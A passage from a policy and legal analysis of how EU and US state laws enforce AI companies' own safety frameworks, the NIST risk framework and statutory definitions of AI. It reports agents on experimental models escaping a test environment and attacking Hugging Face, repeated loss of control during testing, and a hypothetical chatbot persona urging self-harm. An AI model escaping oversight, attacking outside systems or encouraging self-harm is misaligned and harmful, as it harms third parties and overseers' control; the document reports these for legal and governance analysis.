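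The new dates give companies a reason to sell high-risk systems before the rules begin. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design, although providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a company has lawfully sold a single unit by the deadline, it can keep selling identical ones without new certification. For example, a developer whose hiring software is nearly finished in November 2027 would benefit from making its first sale that month.

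## Company safety levels that statutes require companies to follow

The European Union wrote its own list of high-risk uses, but it lets developers of the most capable general-purpose models set the risk tiers for those models. California, New York and Illinois have made much the same choice. All four rely on scales that AI companies began publishing in 2023 as voluntary commitments.

### The scales as companies wrote them

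Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company scale of AI safety levels in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 systems, such as a chess program, posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe. ASL-2 systems showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 systems substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act by themselves to a limited degree. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 later.

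At first, a model's ASL number described both the model and the precautions around it, which was confusing. In October 2024, Anthropic separated the two, using capability thresholds to describe what a model could do and ASLs to describe sets of safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry and covers the ASLs in an appendix.

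The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, graded models from Low to Critical. Since April 2025 the framework has used two levels: High, for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical, for models that could open up new ones. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

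Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company takes precautions. The first version of its framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The company has revised the framework three times, most recently in *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

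All three companies have a threshold for help with weapons. These are the 2025 versions, in paraphrase:

| Company and threshold | Whom the model helps | How much it helps | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first weapons threshold | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significantly, in making or obtaining and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Apply ASL-3 safeguards |
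| OpenAI, High for biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningfully, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Put safeguards in place before deployment |
| Google DeepMind, first weapons level | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Judge the remaining risk acceptable before deployment |

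These similarly worded thresholds cover different cases. A model that taught a novice to make enough of a known poison to kill one family might cross OpenAI's threshold but cause too little harm to cross DeepMind's. None of the three thresholds contains a number. A company's own safety staff can work with words like "significantly" and "meaningfully", but a court may read them quite differently.

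### From promise to duty

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. They promised to set thresholds beyond which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Nobody could fine a company for breaking these promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had published a framework by late 2025.

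The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, came closer to law. A developer that signs the safety chapter must write and carry out a safety framework and define risk tiers based on its models' capabilities. At least one tier must lie above the model's current abilities, which stops a developer from writing a scale whose top tier its model has already reached. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's compulsory duties for models with systemic risk.

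California's SB 53 went further that September. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, and comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The most important verb is "comply with", because without it the law would mainly require companies to have a policy and put it on a website. The official digest printed with *SB 53* leaves that verb out.

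The framework must explain, among other things, what thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects a model against theft. SB 53 doesn't specify what those thresholds should be. California Assembly committee staff noted in July 2025 that the bill did not prescribe "any particular standards" for these frameworks.

Suppose an invented company, Northlight, has this sentence in its framework:

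> We will not release a model that reaches Level B until an outside laboratory has tested it.

If Northlight releases a Level B model without the test, it breaks California law. But it could first replace "an outside laboratory" with "our safety team", publish the new version and give a reason. The same release would then be lawful, although the model would be no safer. Northlight also defines Level B, may change that definition, and decides whether its model has reached it.

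The law does put some conditions on rewriting. The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state doesn't have to approve either. New York and Illinois largely copied these rules:

| Law | Changes to the framework | False statements | Maximum penalty | Outside check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
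| EU code, under the AI Act | Record what changed and why, and send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days | The Act penalises misleading answers to the Commission's requests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can evaluate models |
| California SB 53 | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | Forbidden if materially false or misleading, unless made reasonably and in good faith | $1 million per violation | None required |
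| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | $3 million, for a repeat | Independent audit every year |

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that California's penalties applied as soon as the law took effect in January 2026. For a company just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold for the full duties, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. In Illinois, the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

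In California, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Illinois legislators made the same choice with an amendment that rules out private suits, according to the local radio station Rewind 93.5. Campaigners who think a company has broken its framework can publish the accusation, but the state decides whether to act on it.

The American definitions also exclude many harms. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. A company's framework does not have to cover smaller incidents, even frequent ones.

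### A coding model rated High

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its argument depends on one entry in the framework's table of thresholds, which requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. Misalignment here means pursuing aims the model's developers didn't intend, for instance by deceiving them or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had also made a more general promise not to deploy High models "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized".

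Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project read the table literally. The group argued that the model needed the safeguards because OpenAI had rated it High, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work by itself over long periods. It had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex through its tests or its experts' assessments. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI had shown that the model lacked such autonomy.

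The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, though OpenAI's makes some practical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to go wrong unnoticed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and it mentioned no second condition. It was written before the dispute, so its author had no reason to favour either side. OpenAI's framework also listed long-range autonomy only as a subject for research and set no threshold for it, so on OpenAI's reading a legal duty began at a point that nobody had defined.

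SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification if its clarification materially changed the framework, but not if it only explained what the framework had always meant. California's DMV had a similar choice in 2022, when it described an open-ended citation of SAE's levels as a change without regulatory effect. In both cases, the organization that made the change also chose how to label it, and the label it chose let it avoid a further procedure.

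In contract law, courts tend to read unclear terms against whoever drafted them, but SB 53 has no such rule. When a law imposes penalties, courts often read it narrowly, in favour of the accused, so a company with a vague framework may face less legal risk than one with a clear framework.

If OpenAI had waited for firm evidence instead of rating the model High as a precaution, the disputed clause would not have applied on either reading. This gives developers that want to limit their legal duties a reason to delay such ratings.

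No official finding on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. A penalty would have been small, but every large developer would have learned from a ruling how strictly the state interprets these documents.

### The case California did bring

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

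In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The state opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued, accusing OpenAI of deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

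The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state's allegation that OpenAI failed to comply with "its own internal policies" would fit SB 53 quite well, but the older laws have some advantages for a prosecutor. A court can order a company to end a nuisance, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state can also argue that the testing was dangerous without first showing what OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

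Meanwhile the framework was producing new disputes. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, then unreleased (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company's own scale prompted this useful warning, but the 2025 critique had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI a second time, alleging that it had released Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

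It is much easier to establish whether a company has published a promised document than whether a model has long-range autonomy. If the state wants a simple first case under SB 53, a case over a missing assessment would be a better choice than one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Anthropic and the factor of two

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that AI could help build better AI, which would help build the next generation even faster, until people could no longer keep up with the risks.

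*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises a two-part test in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. The first part is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is met if AI, rather than another factor such as more computing power, is a plausible cause of the increase.

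Over the next four months, different documents gave noticeably different impressions of whether Anthropic had met the test:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | The best estimate is just below 2, but the true figure could plausibly be above it |
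| Early November | Amended prospectus for selling shares | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | Models from July had plausibly crossed the threshold already |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

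METR, the evaluation organisation, had read the private report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR used figures from that report to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more, and this seems right, because readers of the public report would not have known that the company was within 2% of its own threshold on one measure.

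METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about whether they had crossed what METR calls an "early warning threshold". A warning threshold is supposed to be crossed while the danger is still low, so agreement about the risk did not settle whether the models had crossed it.

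*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also made its own estimate, finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so a careful company and a careful critic could use the same data and disagree about whether the models meet it.

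The choice of baseline also affects the result. METR compared recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, but Anthropic's test uses the period before AI helped much. Suppose progress ran at 10 units a year before AI helped, and at 12 during METR's baseline because AI was already contributing a little. Doubling METR's baseline gives 24 units a year, which is 2.4 times the baseline in Anthropic's test. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

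On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that this is consistent with the previous day's system card, because the card concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

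Anthropic's threshold is consistent with SB 53, but the law was not written with this sort of threshold in mind. SB 53 requires a framework to explain how the company decides whether a frontier model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's threshold measures how fast the whole company is progressing, so it can be met even when no existing model meets it. Relying on managers' expectations gives an earlier warning but makes the threshold harder to check, because outsiders can't test those expectations as they can test a model.

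Outsiders can't check much of the evidence about current models either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern given the subject, but the public has to take METR's word for much of the conclusion. SB 53 also allows companies to redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions.

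A prosecutor would probably struggle to prove that the August report violated SB 53. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a framework, but it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic could argue that its best estimate really was below 2.

The prospectus is subject to securities law. A company that sells shares to the public can owe buyers compensation for material errors in its registration statement, often without proof that it meant to mislead them. For a large share sale, that compensation could far exceed $1 million. Anthropic's threshold therefore has legal consequences that don't come from any AI statute, and investors may enforce it more closely than California does.

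### Whether the laws weakened the promises

A law that penalizes companies for breaking their safety commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. Companies' revisions to their safety policies before and after SB 53 became law in September 2025 offer some evidence of whether they did.

Anthropic's revision fits this prediction best. In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company replaced much of its firm promise about dangerous models with recommendations to the industry, which the company itself can't violate. An appendix makes some of the remaining commitments depend on what competitors do.

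But the same revision added duties to publish regular risk reports, set out a roadmap of safety work and obtain outside reviews. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and increase transparency, and argued that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about these limits is, on balance, better than keeping commitments the company won't follow.

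OpenAI loosened its framework before any of the state laws existed. In April 2025 it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the new version covered only specific dangers that OpenAI could name and measure in advance. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under SB 53, such a release could therefore loosen the rules that OpenAI must legally follow.

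Google DeepMind moved in the other direction. It published one version of its Frontier Safety Framework a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 (Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025)) and another in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, judges the later version an improvement overall, partly because of a stricter security standard, but criticises the thin governance section and the continued reliance on the company's internal judgment.

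One company weakened its main promise after the law, another had loosened its framework before it, and a third tightened a standard afterwards. This evidence is much weaker than that in the bond studies, because only a dozen companies have published frameworks and competition, like the law, gives them a reason to promise less. The OpenAI revision suggests that competition would have caused some weakening even without the law.

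Revisions can also fix weaknesses in a company's policy. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). The test in force since July measures the speed-up directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the changes to its policy, along with a new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A statute that fixed the older threshold in its text would have needed an amendment.

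### The case for enforcing what companies write

This flexibility is the main defence of the state laws. Nobody knows yet how to measure most of these dangers well, and a legislature that fixed its own capability thresholds in 2025 would probably have chosen some bad ones. The California Assembly's analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency for both safety and accountability. After the veto of SB 1047, the alternative may well have been no law.

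Before these laws, a company that quietly broke its safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. In California, it now risks a penalty and must publicly explain material changes to the policy. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law because OpenAI's framework was public and the law required OpenAI to follow it. The public can also compare twelve companies' promises and see which are weakest.

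This defence is stronger on whether companies keep their commitments than on what they commit to. The public learns within 30 days why a company lowered a threshold, but the lower threshold still stands. California could fix part of this without writing any thresholds itself. For example, it could make companies wait some months after publishing a weaker version before it takes effect, so that they could not lower a threshold just in time for a release. It could also borrow the European requirement that every scale include at least one tier above the current model.

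Illinois will check how companies apply their frameworks by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all the materials it needs (DLA Piper, 2026). Such an auditor could have examined OpenAI's tests for long-range autonomy or compared the two versions of Anthropic's August report.

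However, the developer pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies have. The independence rules should reduce that conflict, but they can't do much about the standard, which the developer writes. If Northlight rewrites its framework so that its own safety team does the testing, the auditor's job is to confirm that the team did it.

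## The NIST risk framework as a legal defence

The frontier AI laws require large developers to follow documents they wrote themselves. Texas instead offers some legal protection to companies that follow the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Colorado passed a similar defence in 2024 and repealed it two years later.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress told it to write one. It is a guide to process and doesn't grade what AI systems can do. But like SAE's driving levels, it began as a voluntary document that statutes later cited by name.

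### What the framework contains

NIST spent 18 months on the framework and took contributions from more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: decide who is responsible for AI risks, train them and write policies.
- Map: work out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks.
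- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

Each function breaks down into smaller outcomes. Govern has 19, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems and planning for failures in other companies' software.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk by how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. But it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation decides how much risk it is ready to accept. An organisation may also work on only some of the framework's outcomes, and the actions under them "do not constitute a checklist". This flexibility suits a document meant for both hospitals and small software companies, but it makes the framework awkward to use as a test in court.

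In July 2024 NIST added a companion to its risk framework for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the generative AI profile. It describes twelve risks, including help with weapons, confident false answers and content that encourages self-harm, and suggests actions to manage them. NIST wrote it under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and it remained in place after the order was revoked.

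### Colorado's defence and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to LawFuel, it required risk-management programmes aligned with either the NIST framework, which is a voluntary federal guide, or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

The act also made compliance with the framework part of a legal defence. According to the official summary of the original bill, in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), a company needed a programme that complied with a "nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" designated by the bill or the attorney general. It also had to take specified steps to discover and correct violations. The final act named the latest version of the NIST framework, a dynamic reference. HR Dive reported that the burden of proof was on deployers, the companies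 that use a system.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the risk programmes and the duty of reasonable care. It also removes the defences, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes. Until 2030, the attorney general must still give companies 60 days' notice and an opportunity to correct a violation before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

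Losing the defence probably hurts companies less than it seems, because the broad duty it protected them against has gone too. The new duties are also much more specific. For example, if a landlord's software plays a material part in rejecting a tenant, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) requires the landlord to explain the software's role within 30 days. The tenant can also ask for a human review, where this is commercially reasonable, by someone who "does not default to the system output". A court can check whether the explanation arrived on time without interpreting a risk framework. Colorado's attorney general, rather than NIST, will write the detailed rules.

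### The Texas clause

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines or an internal review.

The NIST framework matters only to the internal review defence. That defence is available "if the defendant substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's generative AI profile "or another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems". Following the NIST framework is therefore not a defence by itself, and a company that finds the same violation through testing doesn't need to follow any framework.

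| Law | Document cited | What following it earns | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | Latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or a recognised alternative | A defence, if the company also discovers and corrects the violation | The company |
| Colorado, 2026 replacement | None | No defence | Not applicable |
| Texas, since January 2026 | "Most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognised framework | Protection for violations found by internal review | Not specified |

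Texas courts would probably expect the company to prove its defence, since that is the usual rule. The act also presumes that defendants used "reasonable care", but its main prohibitions depend on intent, so it is unclear how much this presumption adds.

Unlike Colorado's 2024 defence, the Texas clause doesn't require a company to correct a violation, only to discover it. The attorney general can't sue a company that fixes a violation and documents the fix within 60 days of a formal notice, so the defence matters mostly to companies that didn't or couldn't fix the problem in time. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation in an internal review and did nothing about it. A judge would presumably resist that reading, but the text doesn't rule it out.

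### A chatbot in court

Brazos, a hypothetical Austin company, runs a companion chatbot. One of its product managers writes a "tough coach" persona that tells despairing users to hurt themselves. Brazos finds the persona in an internal review four months later and removes it. By then a user has been injured, and a relative complains to the attorney general.

Only the attorney general can sue under the act, which forbids developing or deploying AI in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm. The attorney general might argue that removing the persona can't cure the violation because the injury has already happened. If the court agrees, the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000 per violation.

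To use the NIST route, Brazos would need to produce:

- dated records showing that its review, and not the relative's complaint, uncovered the persona
- evidence that it was managing the risk of self-harm content, such as the name of the person responsible, the test results and the decisions that followed
- an argument that this work amounts to substantial compliance with the profile.

The third item is the hardest. Suppose Brazos had tested the chatbot in 10,000 simulated conversations with despairing users, and the chatbot encouraged self-harm in two of them. NIST gives no acceptable failure rate, so Brazos could say that two was within the tolerance it had set. Brazos might also have skipped some of the suggested actions, and it's unclear what it means to comply with a suggestion. Each side would hire an expert, and the experts would disagree about whether Brazos had complied.

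The attorney general could cite one fairly firm passage in the main framework, under which a company should stop deploying a system if "severe harms are actually occurring", until it can manage the risk. If Brazos knew about the injury and left the persona running for another month, it would struggle to claim that it had followed NIST.

If a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, had found the persona, Brazos would not need to argue about the profile. Its lawyers would much prefer that, so the clause gives companies a stronger reason to run red-team tests than to adopt the framework.

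The intent requirement narrows the defence further. A company breaks this rule only if it meant to encourage self-harm, and a company that meant to can hardly discover the violation later. That leaves cases like this one, where a court treats one employee's intention as the company's. The defence is better suited to duties that don't depend on intent, such as the act's requirement that healthcare providers tell patients when they use AI in treatment. A review could easily find a clinic that had forgotten to do so.

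### The federal rewrite

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommended that NIST revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) warned that companies relying on the framework might then have to supplement it themselves to stay protected against those risks.

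NIST still described the revision as "in progress" in August 2026, thirteen months after the plan. The agency says it has also started on a new profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and published a concept note for it in April 2026.

The plan names the main framework, but the Texas clause cites the generative AI profile. If NIST revised only the framework, the profile would stay as it was in July 2024. Renaming the profile could also cause trouble, because the clause identifies it by name. The federal government now calls AI "super intelligence", but at the end of September 2026 NIST's renamed AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework under its old title.

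NIST could revise the profile by removing some of its twelve risks. Removing "information integrity", which covers disinformation campaigns, would have little effect in Texas, whose act has no general ban on misinformation. Removing harmful bias would matter more, because the act forbids AI developed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. If NIST treated bias testing as part of "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and removed it, a company could comply with the profile without checking its hiring software for bias. The company might then use the defence if a review uncovered deliberate discrimination.

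No Texas legislator would have voted on that change. The Texas legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so a revision published just after a session could remain in effect for well over a year before legislators could respond.

It is uncertain whether state constitutions allow a state to let a federal agency such as NIST change part of its law. The doctrine in *Carter Coal* does not settle this, because it restricts Congress from delegating power to private parties. Some state courts have allowed legislatures to adopt federal rules only as they stood when adopted, while others have accepted later changes too. Texas's best-known case, *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), concerned a private body that charged cotton growers for killing a pest. The state's Supreme Court struck down that arrangement, and one of its tests was whether a public authority could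 review the private body's decisions.

The Texas clause would probably survive a challenge. It doesn't force anyone to follow the NIST framework, and a court still decides whether a company has substantially complied. A judge worried about delegation could also read "most recent version" as the version that existed when the act passed.

It's also hard to see which company would bring the challenge. If NIST made the profile stricter, companies could switch to another recognised framework. If NIST made it more lenient, they could keep using it and benefit. A federal rewrite can therefore make the Texas defence easier to use but can rarely make it harder, much as a third credit rating could only help a bond. The people with a reason to object are consumers, who can't sue under the act, and the attorney general.

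NIST could also weaken the clause by doing nothing, because a dynamic reference keeps a law current only if somebody updates the document it refers to. The 2024 profile leaves out risks that lacked evidence at the time, and it cites research in which chatbots gave "minimal assistance" with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. Two years later, OpenAI couldn't rule out that one of its models had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks.

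### ISO/IEC 42001

Colorado's 2024 act named ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, alongside the NIST framework. Texas doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard would almost certainly count as an internationally recognised framework.

The main advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 in court is that independent auditors can certify a company against it, whereas NIST doesn't offer certification for its framework. A company defending its chatbot could show a judge a certificate instead of arguing about what NIST's suggestions require. But the certificate would cover how the company manages its AI systems, not how the chatbot behaves, and the company would have paid the auditor.

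Anyone can download the NIST documents for free, while ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their standard and sell copies. The relative who complained about Brazos might have to buy one to judge whether the company had followed it. The American rulings on free access would be of limited help, since they concern standards that a law incorporates, and Texas law only accepts the ISO/IEC standard, without naming it.

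The choice between NIST and ISO is less clear on control over revisions. The White House can direct NIST to delete a topic, but it can't direct ISO, where national standards bodies vote. A state that fears political rewriting might reasonably prefer ISO's private standard, although its voters have even less influence over ISO than over NIST.

### Whether following a process makes AI safer

The best argument for these defences is that they give companies a reason to look for problems. Without a defence, an internal review can produce evidence against the company. The Texas attorney general can demand a company's performance metrics and its list of known limitations, so a cautious lawyer might advise against writing much down. Lawyers have less reason to give that advice if the law protects companies that find their own violations.

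By referring to a framework, the legislature also avoids having to specify tests for every kind of AI. A sensible test for a hiring program would be useless for a companion chatbot, and the NIST framework lets each company choose suitable tests.

Companies may produce the documents and change little else. Brazos could fill in a risk register, name a responsible manager and hold quarterly meetings without making its chatbot any less likely to hurt someone. NIST warned in 2023 that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements, and that using the framework alone would not give them the right incentives. A legal defence adds an incentive, but only to do what a court will accept as substantial compliance, and paperwork is the easiest part of that to produce.

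Colorado's 2024 version handled this better than the Texas one because companies also had to correct the problems they found. Texas could add the same condition in one sentence. It could also require the records to predate the complaint, so that a company couldn't assemble its risk programme after receiving the attorney general's letter.

Neither change would show whether the framework works. NIST promised in 2023 to develop ways of measuring whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the number of harms at companies that follow the framework and companies that don't.

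## The statutory definition of AI and the order to call it "Super Intelligence"

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write its risk framework. Many other federal texts cite the act's definition of AI, now at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Congress took the wording from the OECD, whose members had agreed on it in 2019 for a non-binding recommendation to governments.

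### Four versions of one definition

The OECD has since revised its definition, and the EU adopted most of the revision. All four versions describe AI as a "machine-based system", but they differ in the details:

| | OECD, 2019 | US statute | OECD, 2023 revision | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" |
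| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Same | Adds "content" | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Method | Not stated | Perceives its surroundings, builds models of them automatically, uses the models to suggest options | "Infers" outputs from its input | "Infers" outputs from its input |
| What it influences | Real or virtual environments | Same | Physical or virtual environments | Same as OECD 2023 |
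| Autonomy | "Varying levels" | Left out | Varies, as does adaptiveness after deployment | "Varying levels", and the system "may" adapt after deployment |

The American method clause is the definition's second sentence, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* includes but news reports usually omit. A thermostat arguably fits the first sentence, because a person sets its objective and it decides when to heat a real room. But it doesn't build a model of anything, so a court that treated the second sentence as a requirement would exclude it. A spam filter that learned from old emails would meet both sentences.

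The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and included it in a wider update of the recommendation in May 2024. The old wording probably covers ChatGPT, since a language model technically predicts the next word, but the explicit mention of "content" makes that argument unnecessary. The European Commission had already listed content in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so the two bodies seem to have borrowed from each other. "Implicit" objectives cover aims that a system picks up from its training data without anyone writing them down.

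None of this reached the American statute, which still has the 2019 wording that Congress copied.

### Where legislators get their definitions

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, tried to trace where such definitions come from. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a term like "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They kept 37 of the 896 papers that remained after removing duplicates. They also went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of AI models, counting some twice.

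Most of the definitions in the regulations and standards that the researchers selected came from a few sources, above all the OECD's 2019 explanatory paper and a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The selection doesn't cover every law in the world, but the finding is plausible.

Sun and colleagues think this has helped countries harmonise their rules but has also spread the OECD's ambiguities, especially about where a model ends and a system begins. They would define the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus components such as the interface. California's SB 53, for example, defines an "artificial intelligence model" in nearly the same words the OECD uses for an AI *system*, so a developer could reasonably wonder whether the filters around its chatbot are part of the regulated model.

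Cavello and colleagues sort the definitions in existing and proposed laws into four lineages:

- The 2018 defence authorisation act, Congress's first legal definition of AI, gives five alternative descriptions, including a system "designed to think or act like a human".
- The OECD's "AI system" is the ancestor of section 9401(3) and the EU's definition.
- The "automated decision system" of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill of 2019, covers software according to the decisions it affects, whatever technique it uses.
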